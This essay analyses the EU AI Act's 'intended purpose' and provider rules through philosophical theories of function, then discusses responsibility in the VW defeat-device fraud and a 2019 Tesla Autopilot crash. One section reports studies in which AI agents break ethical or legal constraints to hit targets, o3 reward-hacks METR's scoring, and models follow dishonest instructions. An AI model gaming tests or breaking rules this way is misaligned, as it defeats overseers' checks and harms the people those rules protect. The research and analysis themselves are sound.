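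None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems on the list and a year later for systems in regulated products, but EU legislators postponed both dates in an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the list, including recruitment tools, and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

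The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current definitions in Article 3. A system's intended purpose is "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. This purpose is determined only by what the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. If a chatbot's documents exclude ranking job applicants, an employer who uses it for that is misusing it in the legal sense, even if the ranking is good.

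The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many other products. This definition covers only what the model can do and doesn't mention a purpose. Yet the Act defines the performance of an AI system as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so whoever states the purpose also sets the standard for judging whether the system works.

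The European Commission's copy of the amended *Article 25* lists three ways another party can become the provider of a high-risk system. The party can put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk. The original company then stops being the provider of that system. It must still give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

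It is unclear how an employer could change a chatbot's intended purpose if the maker's documents define that purpose. Data Protection Report nevertheless lists using a general tool for a high-risk purpose as one way to become a provider. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may explain when misuse becomes a new purpose. Philosophers have worked on nearly the same problem for decades, mostly using examples like screwdrivers and spoons.

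### Designing without making anything

On Wybo Houkes and Vermaas's account of design, the employer could well be a designer. They start from the use plan, the series of actions by which a user reaches a goal. To make coffee, for example, one pours water into the pot, fills a filter with ground coffee and so on. Using a percolator means carrying out such a plan. Designing means constructing a plan and communicating it to people who may want to reach the goal. Designers often describe a new object for the plan, but they don't have to, so someone can design without making anything.

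Their best example is aspirin. People take an occasional high dose for pain, or a low dose every day to prevent blood clots. The tablet is the same, but it belongs to two use plans with different goals. Each plan had its own group of designers, and the second group did not need to invent a new drug.

This account easily explains creative use. A decorator who opens a tin of paint with a screwdriver is following her own plan, and she begins to design only when she recommends it to others. Even then, the screwdriver is not properly a tin opener, because society privileges some plans, usually those from recognised designers. The account explains uses discovered by accident just as easily. Aspirin thinned people's blood long before any doctor prescribed it for that reason, but this was only a side effect until someone made a plan that used it.

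Hardly anyone reads a kettle's manual, but most people received the plan for using one by watching a parent. It is less clear whether someone who works it out from the handle and the switch has received the plan, unless a recognisable shape can itself communicate one. The plan for using a spoon can reach today's users through a long chain of earlier users, even though nobody knows who designed the first spoon. But some tools may have developed so gradually that nobody ever planned them in their present form, and for these the account requires a designer who may not have existed.

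### The three conditions of the ICE theory

Houkes and Vermaas use these plans to explain what a function is. The initials of their ICE theory stand for the intentional, causal and evolutionary elements that it combines. The theory gives the conditions under which a person may justifiably ascribe a capacity to an object as its function, relative to a use plan and to some body of evidence:

- **I:** The person believes that the object has the capacity, and that the plan reaches its goal partly because of that capacity.
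- **C:** The person can justify these beliefs from the evidence.
- **E:** The person has communicated the plan to others and testified to these beliefs, or has received the plan together with testimony that its designer holds them.

A car's noise is not one of its functions, because no plan for driving somewhere relies on it. A daily aspirin meets all three conditions if a doctor believes it prevents clots by thinning the blood, can cite trials, and recommends it to patients on that basis.

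The C condition makes the ICE theory strict. Dowsing rods don't find water, for example, and someone with no good evidence that they do cannot justifiably ascribe that function to them, however many people sell them with instructions. Houkes and Vermaas developed the theory for material objects, so applying it to software extends it, but a program's capacities can play the same part in a plan as a drug's.

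### What people keep copying

In *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan held that a thing's proper function is, roughly, the effect that explains why its ancestors reproduced. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, since animals have hearts today because earlier hearts pumped blood.

Beth Preston extended this idea to artefacts in *Why is a Wing like a Spoon?* (1998). People have copied spoons for thousands of years because earlier spoons were good for eating and stirring, which explains what spoons are for without referring to an original designer. Preston recognises a second sort of function, the role a thing currently plays in a larger system, whatever its history.

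This is an advantage with traditional tools, but a new invention has no ancestors. Millikan can reply that it derives a function from its maker's intention, but then its function depends on the designer again. Preston can say that a prototype has only a current role, and acquires a proper function once people begin to copy it because of what it does. That may be acceptable in metaphysics, but it would make a poor rule for regulators, because an AI system could reject thousands of applicants before it had a selection history. As Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) points out, a provider must assess its system's intended use before putting it on the market, and a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

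### The coin detector in Panama

Daniel Dennett gives the maker's word less weight than Houkes and Vermaas do. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), he imagines a device in a vending machine that accepts American quarters. The owner ships the machine to Panama, where the device accepts the local quarter-balboa coins equally well. In New York, accepting such a coin would have been an error. But if people in Panama install the device because it accepts quarter-balboas, then it is for detecting them, even though nothing inside it has changed.

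In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (1990), Dennett concludes that an inventor is just another user. The inventor usually knows more about the device than others, but can be wrong about what it is for. We have to interpret an artefact as an archaeologist interprets an unfamiliar tool, by asking what it would be good for and what would explain its parts.

Almost everything is good for something, but some uses explain very little about how a thing is built. A laptop can hold a door open, for example, even though a doorstop doesn't need a screen. Dennett's method therefore works well for specialised machines but is less informative about a language model, because much of what makes the model good at ranking applicants also makes it good at summarising novels.

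A company can easily state a harmless purpose, which gives legislators a practical reason to agree with Dennett. From 2 December 2026, the 2026 amendments ban AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) forbids companies to market a system intended for this. Even if the company states a different purpose, the ban also covers a system that lacks reasonable safeguards and whose design, training or functions make such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome.

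### Play-Doh and WD-40

Language models seem to have changed function during their development. Because developers first train a model to predict the next word, some people conclude that predicting words is all it does. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, reply with the example of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children played with it, and the manufacturer started to sell it as a toy and improve it as one, adding colours and moulds. They hold that Play-Doh is now a toy, not a wallpaper cleaner that people use as a toy.

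They contrast it with WD-40, which its makers developed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant or to remove rust, but Grzankowski and colleagues find little evidence that the company has changed the main product to improve it for either use, so they call it only a water displacer. In their view, a new use changes what a thing is only if it also guides the thing's further development.

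Chatbots pass this test because their later training rewards answers that satisfy users and have an agreeable tone. Answering questions has guided their development, as play guided Play-Doh's. The same reasoning explains why people don't call a language model a mere number cruncher. It does only arithmetic, but its developers tuned that arithmetic to predict words. Grzankowski and colleagues add that word prediction leaves too much unexplained. For example, a model trained on baseball and one trained on baking both predict words, but only the baking model can give instructions for whisking an egg.

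The argument about chatbots is convincing, but the verdict on WD-40 is doubtful. The company promotes WD-40 as a lubricant, so on the use-plan account it has communicated a plan for using it that way. If the AI Act's definition applied to oil, this advertising would make lubrication an intended purpose. Preston could add that the factory presumably keeps making WD-40 partly because people buy it for squeaky hinges. Only the requirement that the manufacturer must have altered the product rules this function out, and it is hard to see why an alteration should be necessary, since aspirin became a blood thinner without one.

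Grzankowski and colleagues also compare learning from rewards with natural selection. A response that succeeds is given more weight and becomes more frequent, just as a successful type of animal becomes more common in a population. If this comparison holds, a selection-history theorist should say that a model's function is to do whatever earned it rewards in training. This includes giving useful answers and anything else the raters happened to like, such as flattery. The developer would regard flattery as a fault, and on the use-plan account the developer can be right, because nobody recommended the chatbot as a source of flattery.

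### Who ranks the applicants

Suppose the employer's personnel department writes a standard request for the chatbot to score each application out of ten and give reasons. The request includes a description of the job. The department sends it to all its recruiters and tells them to interview the twenty applicants with the highest scores.

By the standards of Houkes and Vermaas, the department has designed a ranking tool because it constructed a plan and communicated it, even though it wrote no code and left the chatbot unchanged. A single recruiter who pastes in a few applications has not designed anything, because she hasn't passed her plan on. This suggests a sensible answer to the puzzle about Article 25, which is that someone changes a system's purpose when they set up a new use for others to follow, while one improvised use is only misuse. The Act does not draw the line there, and the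 Commission or a court may draw it elsewhere.

The department may still fail the C condition. It needs evidence that the chatbot can tell stronger applicants from weaker ones, and a paragraph of reasons beside each score doesn't provide it. The department could compare old rankings with how well people later did in the job, or check whether the scores change when it changes only the names. If it has done no such checks, it has designed a plan but is not entitled to say that ranking applicants is the chatbot's function.

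On a selection-history view, the chatbot does not have the function of ranking applicants on the first day, whatever the department has written. It would acquire that function if employers kept buying it to rank applicants and the developer kept producing it for that reason. The developer and its customers would then have shaped the product together, perhaps without any of them planning it, so no single party would be the designer in the ordinary sense.

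Dennett would say that neither the developer nor the department can decide what the system is for just by stating a purpose. If the department's instructions call the scores "decision support", but the recruiters never open an application with a score below six, the system is for rejecting people. Whoever put it to that use has about as good a claim to be its designer as the company that built it.

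Under the Act, a chatbot's intended purpose depends at first on how the company describes it. In draft guidelines published in May 2026, the European Commission takes the view that if a company presents a system as broadly useful, without consistent limits, the system's intended purposes include high-risk uses, especially where those uses are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding these uses in the terms of service is not enough if the company's advertising promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls this effectively a presumption and notes that many providers explicitly mention recruitment in their marketing.

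On this reading, if the company has sold the chatbot as an assistant for every kind of office work, it is already the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer is only a deployer. If the company has clearly and consistently excluded recruitment, the chatbot was not high-risk, and the employer may become the provider by giving it a new purpose. The department did the same thing in both cases, and on the use-plan account it is the designer of the ranking tool in both, but the law can make the employer the provider only in the second case.

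According to Data Protection Report, the employer cannot avoid the high-risk classification under the Commission's draft by having a person make the final decision, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. There are exceptions for narrow or preparatory tasks, and software that only extracts information from CVs can qualify. But the draft gives automated ranking as an example of a high-risk use.

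This treatment of vague marketing is reasonable. A company that earns money by promising help with everything shouldn't be able to say afterwards that it had no particular use in mind. But it also gives chatbot companies a strong incentive to exclude every use on the list. An employer who ignores the exclusion may then have a provider's duties for a model that it did not train and cannot inspect, while Article 25 excuses the company that could explain the model from helping. A separate paragraph requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on what information to share, but a company that has forbidden a use has little reason to sign. The rule works best as a warning to employers to buy a product built and tested for recruitment.

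The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Most real cases also involve more parties than this one. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes companies that provide models, companies that train them further, companies that build them into products, and deployers. Any of them might have written the instruction that defines a good applicant for the chatbot.

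### A tool for nothing in particular

All this assumes that a general chatbot has a use plan for the employer to replace, and it may not have one. Houkes and Vermaas noticed this problem in 2009 with mobile phones, which had acquired so many uses that they belonged to many definite plans "or none clearly". A chatbot's makers invite people to type whatever they like into an empty box. If there is no plan, the chatbot has no function under the ICE theory, which makes it hard to say when the chatbot malfunctions.

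Still, the makers do tell users to type a request, read the answer, and check anything important. This is a use plan that leaves out the goal. Writing paper comes with a similar plan, and it has a function even though the manufacturer lets others decide what to write. But a plan without a goal sets a low standard. A chatbot that produces gibberish is clearly broken, whereas the makers' plan gives no way to tell whether one that ranks applicants badly is broken too.

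The usual reply is that whoever builds on the model becomes the designer. This is right about purpose, and it fits Article 25, which moves the provider's role to the party that changes the purpose. When a personnel department uses a model to rank job applicants, that goal comes from the department, just as the content of a letter comes from the writer and not from the paper mill. Unlike paper, however, a model may tend to favour some applicants over others because of its training, and the department did not choose these tendencies and may not know about them. The department can take over the purpose completely while the developer keeps most of the knowledge and control.

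Sometimes a user gets a detailed use plan that no person constructed. For example, a recruiter might complain to the chatbot about the four hundred applications, and the chatbot might offer to score them and suggest five criteria. Under the E condition, a user can rely on testimony that the plan's designer believes it will work, but this plan has no designer with such a belief. The developer trained the model to make helpful offers and never considered this one. It seems to follow that the recruiter cannot rely on anyone else's justification. She has to check for herself that the plan works, and if she passes it on to her colleagues, she becomes its designer.

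It is less clear how the Act would apply to that conversation. The definition of intended purpose refers to the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation, but does not specify whether a chatbot's offer counts as a statement by the provider. If it does, a company contradicts itself when its terms forbid ranking applicants but its chatbot offers to rank them. The European Commission wants providers to describe any limits on use coherently in all their materials. A company could remove the contradiction by training its chatbot to decline to rank applicants.

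## The Volkswagen defeat device, and AI systems that cheat to reach a target

Volkswagen (VW) left a use of its software out of its documents because that use was illegal, whereas a chatbot company may leave a use out to avoid a provider's duties. From model year 2009, VW sold "clean diesel" cars in the United States. It told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which has to certify new models, that the cars met the limits for nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of pollutants that harm health. But the cars met the limits only during tests, because VW had installed software that recognised when a car was being tested.

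In 2018, Johnson and Verdicchio used this fraud to explain their model of triadic agency. The case fits the model because the software was essential to the fraud and some people clearly intended it, but it is hard to say how far up the company those people were. Johnson and Verdicchio also imagined a future in which an AI system, not a team of engineers, invents the same device.

### What the software did

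VW pleaded guilty to three crimes in 2017. Regulators test a car on rollers, using a driving pattern that they publish in advance. According to the statement of facts in the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, when VW's software recognised this pattern, it ran the engine in a mode that met the NOx limit. On the road it used another mode, in which the emission controls did much less, and the cars sometimes emitted 35 times as much NOx as US standards allowed. American law calls such software a defeat device. In a study by West Virginia University, two VW diesels on ordinary roads emitted up to about 40 times the limit. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives a figure of up to nine times the limit for the larger 3.0-litre engines, and a total of about 590,000 affected cars in the United States.

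The fraud made the cars easier to sell. The larger engines cleaned their exhaust with a solution of urea and water from a tank in the car. Using enough of it on the road would have required a bigger tank, which would have left less room in the boot. Drivers would also have needed a service more often.

Even the defeat device did something its designers had not planned. Around 2012, parts began to fail in some of the cars with smaller engines. VW's engineers suspected that the software was leaving cars in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. They made the software better at telling a test from normal driving, and VW installed the new version when customers brought their cars in for maintenance. Employees told the owners that the update would improve their cars.

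### Who told whom

According to VW's top managers, whose account Johnson and Verdicchio summarised, the engineers realised that their engines would never meet the standard without a large investment, didn't want to bring bad news to their superiors, and solved the problem on their own by adding the device. Johnson and Verdicchio still placed some blame on the managers, who had set both goals, performance and clean test results, and had created a company in which engineers were afraid to admit failure. But on the managers' account, they may never have intended to break the law.

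VW admitted to a different set of facts. The idea for the software came from its subsidiary Audi. In May 2006 a VW engineer warned colleagues by email that Audi's version was purely a way to cheat the test and that they absolutely could not use it in that form for the American engine. That autumn, with their supervisors' support, engineers took their objections to the head of engine development for the VW brand. At a meeting in November, the department head decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. The next department head let the project continue after another heated meeting in October 2007.

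So the engineers did bring bad news to their superiors, and a senior manager told them to carry on. They did not act alone, but this does not settle what the company's most senior people knew, because "supervisors" in the statement of facts means senior employees below the Management Board. VW also negotiated that document with prosecutors, and it states that it does not contain everything they knew.

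German courts have since convicted people higher up the company. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud. According to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025), the man who ran diesel development from 2007 to 2011 received four and a half years in prison over the sale of more than two million cars. The most senior defendant, formerly the VW brand's board member for development, received a suspended sentence. According to dpa-AFX's *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025), the presiding judge said that many people had developed the engines, dividing the labour within a very hierarchical system, and that some people with key roles were not even on trial.

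dpa-AFX's *Emotionale Schlussworte im Betrugsprozess zur Dieselaffäre* (2025) reports that the defendants gave conflicting accounts of what they had told each other. Engineers who had allegedly proposed the device said they had raised concerns and warned of the consequences. Their superiors said people had discussed problems with them, but never anything illegal. All four defendants saw themselves as scapegoats, and they have appealed.

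It is still unclear what Martin Winterkorn, VW's chief executive at the time, knew. *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025) reports the prosecutors' allegation that he knew about the software by May 2014, well before he says he did. He denies any responsibility. According to AWP's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten*, the court has provisionally halted his case because he is too ill to stand trial, and the law presumes him innocent.

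Only the convictions at Audi are final. dpa-AFX's *Urteil gegen Ex-Audi-Chef ist rechtskräftig* reports that a Munich court convicted Rupert Stadler, Audi's former chief executive, because he stopped selling the cars far too late, although he had not ordered the manipulation. The court also convicted a department head who, under time pressure, had asked his staff for "intelligent solutions" to demands they could hardly meet.

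### A user, a designer and a device

Johnson and Verdicchio describe a triad of user, designer and artefact. The user commissions a designer to achieve a goal, and the designer makes an artefact that supplies the causal power the people lack. At VW, the user was top management, which wanted a car that would pass the American test and still perform well. The engineers were the designers, and the artefact was the defeat device, which controlled the engine. Johnson and Verdicchio hold that all three were essential to the fraud and that the agency behind it belongs to all three together.

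Johnson and Verdicchio considered simply listing the people's intentions and the device's effects, but decided that this would miss how the two interact. The device carried out what the engineers wanted, but it also helped shape what they wanted, because nobody can plan to cheat a test with software unless such software is possible. Actor-network theory also counts things among the contributors to an outcome, but Johnson and Verdicchio concentrate on users, designers and artefacts because they want to find out who is responsible.

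The triad is closer to joint action than most theories of distributed agency are. When managers delegate a goal and engineers accept it, both groups intend to achieve it. But the device intends nothing, so only the people act jointly, and someone who preferred to call the device equipment could describe the VW case in the same way.

We also need more than one triad to describe the corrected history. The head of engine development received a goal from above and passed it on to the engineers, so he was a designer to the board and a commissioning user to the engineers. The engineers worked with programmers at an outside firm that VW half owned. The model allows us to link triads in this way. But if we merge everyone above the engineers into "top management", we leave out the person who heard the objections and overruled them.

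Although they divide agency three ways, Johnson and Verdicchio give responsibility only to humans. One reason is that blame depends on intentions. Malice requires an intention, and in their view so does negligence, so software can be guilty of neither. Their other reason is practical. They regard responsibility as a way of getting people to behave well, because people are more careful about things they expect to answer for. We should therefore place it on those who can make a bad outcome less likely.

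The practical reason does not apply to AI models, even though developers can change how a model behaves by rewarding some of its outputs. The developers decide what to reward and need a motive to do it properly, which blaming the model would not give them.

This argument works only if blame reaches the people who made the decisions. VW puts the total cost of the scandal at about €33 billion. In a 2021 settlement, Winterkorn agreed to pay the company €11.2 million and Stadler €4.1 million. dpa-AFX's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* reports that a court in Celle has declared the shareholders' approval of Stadler's settlement invalid. VW can still challenge that ruling, and the court has yet to decide on Winterkorn's settlement. If the company pays nearly the whole bill, its shareholders have a strong reason to watch their managers, but a manager's own reason to refuse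 to take part in fraud is much weaker. The threat of prison gives managers a stronger reason, because the company can't serve the sentence for them.

### If an AI had designed it

In Johnson and Verdicchio's imagined version, VW replaces its engineers with an AI that can design software. The managers tell it to get the car through the EPA's test without making the car more expensive. The AI reports that it has succeeded, and the car passes easily. The EPA then discovers that the AI has built in essentially the same defeat device.

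The designer in the triad is now a machine. Johnson and Verdicchio hold that the AI has only causal agency, like the device it wrote. The managers are the only members with intentions, so any responsibility within this triad is theirs. But Johnson and Verdicchio don't conclude that the managers are to blame for everything. They ask what the managers were thinking when they gave the AI the goal, and this leads to an earlier triad, in which the managers hired software engineers to build the AI.

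Johnson and Verdicchio look for particular failings in that earlier triad. The managers might have asked for a system that solves problems whether or not the solutions are legal. The engineers might have ignored an instruction to keep the system within the law, or never asked whether it would have to obey any laws. Johnson and Verdicchio leave open who would be guilty, because that depends on which of these things happened, but they argue that an inquiry would still be about what people did.

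Johnson and Verdicchio apply the same method to a case in which a superintelligent AI sets its own goal, designs the solution and carries it out. The AI is then user, designer and artefact at once. They would trace the history back to a triad that includes people, however far back that is. Those people might be negligent for delegating goals to machines without adequately limiting what the machines could do.

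### Agents under a target

Companies now routinely give coding agents a goal and have them write the software, as in the first half of the VW scenario. Several experiments have tested the second half, whether an agent will break a rule to reach its goal.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, wrote 40 workplace scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety constraint. Each scenario has two versions, one that orders the agent to achieve the result and one that only puts it under pressure to do well. This separates obedience from behaviour closer to that of the imagined AI, where nobody asked for a violation. The twelve language models tested had violation rates from 1.3 to 71.4 per cent, with nine of them between 30 and 50 per cent. In many cases, a model that had broken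 a constraint rated the same conduct as unethical when the researchers asked it to assess what it had done.

These rates don't measure how often agents break rules in ordinary work, because Li and colleagues built every scenario so that the target and the rule would conflict, and most office tasks contain no such conflict. The wide range across models is more informative. If one model broke the rules in about one run in a hundred and another in most runs, cheating depends on how developers trained the model, which they can be asked to explain, and is not an unavoidable result of giving a machine a target.

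The rate also depends on the task. In June 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported that in about 30 per cent of runs on one set of research problems, OpenAI's model o3 tried to get a high score without doing the task as intended. On a larger set of software tasks, it did so in fewer than 1 per cent of runs. A likely reason is that, on the research problems, the model could see much more of how METR would score it. When METR asked the model afterwards whether the user had wanted such a solution, it answered no ten times out of ten.

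Those answers make it harder to explain o3's behaviour as a simple misunderstanding of the instructions, but they don't prove that it intended to cheat. A model can produce the correct answer to a question about what users want without having used that information during the task. In VW's case, emails and witnesses show that the engineers knew at the time what the regulators wanted.

So an AI that breaks a rule to hit a target is no longer just a thought experiment, although this happened in tests and not in products sold to customers. The managers in Johnson and Verdicchio's story mentioned a test and a price but no law, whereas the scenarios of Li and colleagues included the constraint, and the agents often broke it anyway. A company could therefore tell its agent to obey the law and still end up with an illegal product. If the company knew about results like these, it would find it hard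 to argue that this instruction was an adequate limit.

### Asking for profit

Delegation also changes how people behave. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues ran experiments based on a game in which a participant sees the result of a die roll and reports the number. Higher numbers earn more money, and it is easy to lie. When participants reported the numbers themselves, about 95 per cent were honest.

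Other participants had a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how participants could instruct it. Some wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows two, report two". To cheat, they had to write down a lie, and about 75 per cent stayed honest. Some chose the examples the machine would learn from, which came from people who had been honest or dishonest to different degrees. Fewer of these participants were honest. The rest only set a goal, by choosing a point on a scale between accuracy and profit, and between 12 and 16 per cent of them chose full honesty.

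The participants who set a goal never had to say anything false. They asked for profit, and the machine determined what to report. Their request seems very similar to that of the department head at Audi who asked for intelligent solutions, and it is a problem for a theory that traces responsibility through intentions. If people can get a dishonest result without ordering it, their instructions may show nothing worse than ambition. Investigators would have to ask what they could expect the machine to do with the goal, and whether they avoided finding out.

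The stakes were small, and any losses came out of the research budget. People may be more careful when a lie could send them to prison or poison the air. Still, the differences between the groups are large, and participants in every group had the same reason to cheat but differed in how explicitly they had to ask for it.

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language, then gave them to language models and human agents. The models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Adding warnings to the models' instructions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Specific prohibitions worked better than general appeals to ethics.

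This suggests that replacing the engineers at VW would have removed a check on the company as well as their labour. They objected in 2006, and other employees objected again when the company wanted to extend the software. In August 2015 one employee disobeyed superiors and gave California's regulators the first real indication of what the cars were doing. None of this prevented the fraud, which lasted for years, so human designers are an unreliable safeguard. But a manager who wants people to do something illegal has to persuade or frighten them, and they can testify later.

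### Whether a program could intend anything

Johnson and Verdicchio's claim that the AI designer has no intentions is the weakest part of their argument. They say AI and intentions differ in kind because AI is computational and intentions are not, but their opponents dispute exactly that second premise. Computationalism, the view that mental states are a kind of computation, has many defenders among philosophers and cognitive scientists. Johnson and Verdicchio admit they have no decisive evidence against it, but answer that people who predict AI with humanlike intentions have no evidence for their side either.

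That is a fair reply to someone who assumes that a future AI will have desires. But it leaves the question open, so it can't support the statement that the AI has only causal agency. Most of their conclusion does not depend on that statement. They say that people would remain responsible even if an AI did come to have intentions, because people would have built it and handed tasks over to it. Their practical reason for blaming people also still holds. But they would lose the claim that *only* people could be responsible, because that claim depends on machines lacking whatever responsibility requires.

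In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa reaches a similar conclusion without this assumption. She accepts that an AI system can have minimal agency without mental states, as long as it is distinct from its surroundings, does something by itself, and does it according to a goal or norm. But she distinguishes agents with their own goals, such as human adults, from systems whose goals come from people. An AI can set sub-goals, but they serve a purpose that somebody gave it. She argues that even if scientists made artificial organisms that could reproduce, we would explain the offspring by the aims of the research project, such as producing each generation more cheaply than by building it from scratch.

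An agent that cheats to reach a target is a good test of this view, because it seems to pursue something that nobody wanted. Popa would say that the target still came from people. She also requires designers to consider other norms a system should not undermine. Her example is a robot toy that learns to amuse a child by racing around the flat and then runs into the child. The robot served its goal but broke a norm of safety that its designers should have considered.

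This works well for the toy, but a system can meet a target without serving its purpose. The EPA's test exists to keep the air clean, and a car passes it by producing a low number. An AI that cheated to produce that number would be following a goal that people had written down while defeating their reason for setting it. Even when people set the goal, they may not have wanted what the AI did to reach it. Popa's account explains why people should investigate the design better than it explains why the machine behaved as it did.

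### Drivers and regulators

The user in the triad is the commissioning user, so the model leaves out the people who drove the cars. But the cars would have emitted nothing without drivers, and owners even brought them in for the update that made the fraud work better.

An inquiry into blame at VW can leave out the drivers with little harm, because the company had deceived them, but end users can't always be left out. Someone who asks a general chatbot to rank job applicants is an end user who also sets the goal. The company trained the model before that goal existed, so the user never delegated anything to its engineers. We could describe this as two triads, one in which the company builds the model and one in which the user gives the model a task. The user is the only human in the second triad. This analysis would then concentrate responsibility on the person who may know least about how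 the system works, unless we also trace it back to the company.

Regulators are missing too. According to Popa, institutions that approve an AI system or certify its safety may share responsibility. She discusses software that monitors a patient's mental health and wrongly classifies the patient as recovered. The designers may be at fault, but so may a doctor who judged the software suitable for that patient. The EPA is less open to criticism, since VW lied to it. After the scandal, the agency announced that it would screen for defeat devices, so if it missed another, it could not say that it had not expected one.

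### How far back to go

Tracing a harm back to the nearest people is useful only if those people could have done something about it. Suppose VW had bought its AI from another company, whose engineers had built a general system and never thought about cars. Those engineers would be in the last triad that includes human designers, but they could hardly have predicted a defeat device. Some philosophers see a responsibility gap in cases like this.

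Johnson and Verdicchio grant that it is difficult to hold anyone responsible when the human decision is far removed from the machine's behaviour, but they say it is not impossible, at least for negligence. But negligence normally means failing to take care against something a reasonable person would have foreseen. Having taken part in an early step is not enough, or we would blame the people who invented the computer. Popa agrees that we shouldn't blame people for what they could not fully control. She would examine the whole process of design and approval instead of searching for one guilty individual, and she wants designers to correct a system once it has gone wrong. Correcting the system helps protect other people, but it does not settle who owes anything to the person already harmed.

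People can foresee more now than they could in 2018, however. A developer who had never heard of an AI breaking a rule to reach a target could have claimed that the imagined case surprised them. Developers today can look up how often particular models do this, so they can foresee the kind of failure, if not its details. The engineers who built the general system would still not be responsible for knowing about emissions tests, but they could be responsible for warning customers that the system sometimes breaks rules to meet a target, and for training it to do so less often.

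The buyer can check the result in a way the designer didn't anticipate. The West Virginia researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. A carmaker that let an AI design its engine software could do the same before selling any cars, without needing to understand the AI.

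## The 2019 Tesla crash: a jury divides fault between driver and car maker

Unlike Volkswagen's engineers, who wrote software to deceive a regulator, Tesla's engineers wrote software to keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. On the night of a fatal crash in Florida, it may have worked as designed. The user was also much closer to the harm than anyone at VW, since he was in the driver's seat with his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025 a federal jury had to divide responsibility in numbers, which philosophers who write about shared agency rarely have to do, and found the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent.

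### Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home from his office to Key Largo in a Tesla Model S he had bought that year. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts, on which the two sides largely agreed before the trial. McGee had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's name for a set of driver-assistance features. Its cruise control manages the car's speed and distance from the car ahead, and Autosteer keeps the car centred in its lane. On Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road, the cruise control would not go above 45 miles per hour, so McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. The dashboard displayed a warning that the cruise control would not brake, but the car continued to steer itself.

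McGee then dropped his phone and reached down to pick it up. The car ran past a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

The car's computer had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian. But the car gave no audible warning, and its emergency brakes never came on. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 45 metres away.

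In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) explained that the car did not act on what it had detected because the detection software was running in "shadow mode", in which it collects data for developing future features but cannot steer or brake. The car's active emergency braking system responded only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane. Tesla says every other car with such a system had the same limit in 2019, and that one designed to respond to more situations would sometimes have stopped the car for things that weren't there.

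McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about eleven seconds at his speed, and that he knew the car would not stop for stop signs. But he testified that he had expected it to stop for a parked car. "I trusted the technology too much," he told the jury, according to Fortune (2025).

Tesla had some warning about McGee. Autopilot checks whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and sounds an alarm if it doesn't detect them. A driver who ignores too many alarms gets a "strikeout", which locks him out of Autopilot. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often got around the lockout by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. He had already had one strikeout on the fatal journey. Tesla recorded all this but didn't significantly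 restrict his use of the system.

The alarm could not have helped in the last seconds, because McGee had a hand on the wheel while he looked for the phone on the floor. Tesla was using hands on the wheel as a proxy for attention.

### What Tesla had told its drivers

According to the owner's manual, Autosteer was only for use on highways and limited-access roads by a fully attentive driver. In the EU AI Act's terms, Card Sound Road was outside the system's intended purpose, but the car still let McGee switch on Autopilot there.

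Tesla's publicity had been less cautious. Tesla captioned one commercial with the claim that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. In 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the car's radar would detect any large, dense object in its path, even an alien spaceship, and make the car brake. Two days before the crash, he predicted that human intervention would soon make Tesla's cars less safe.

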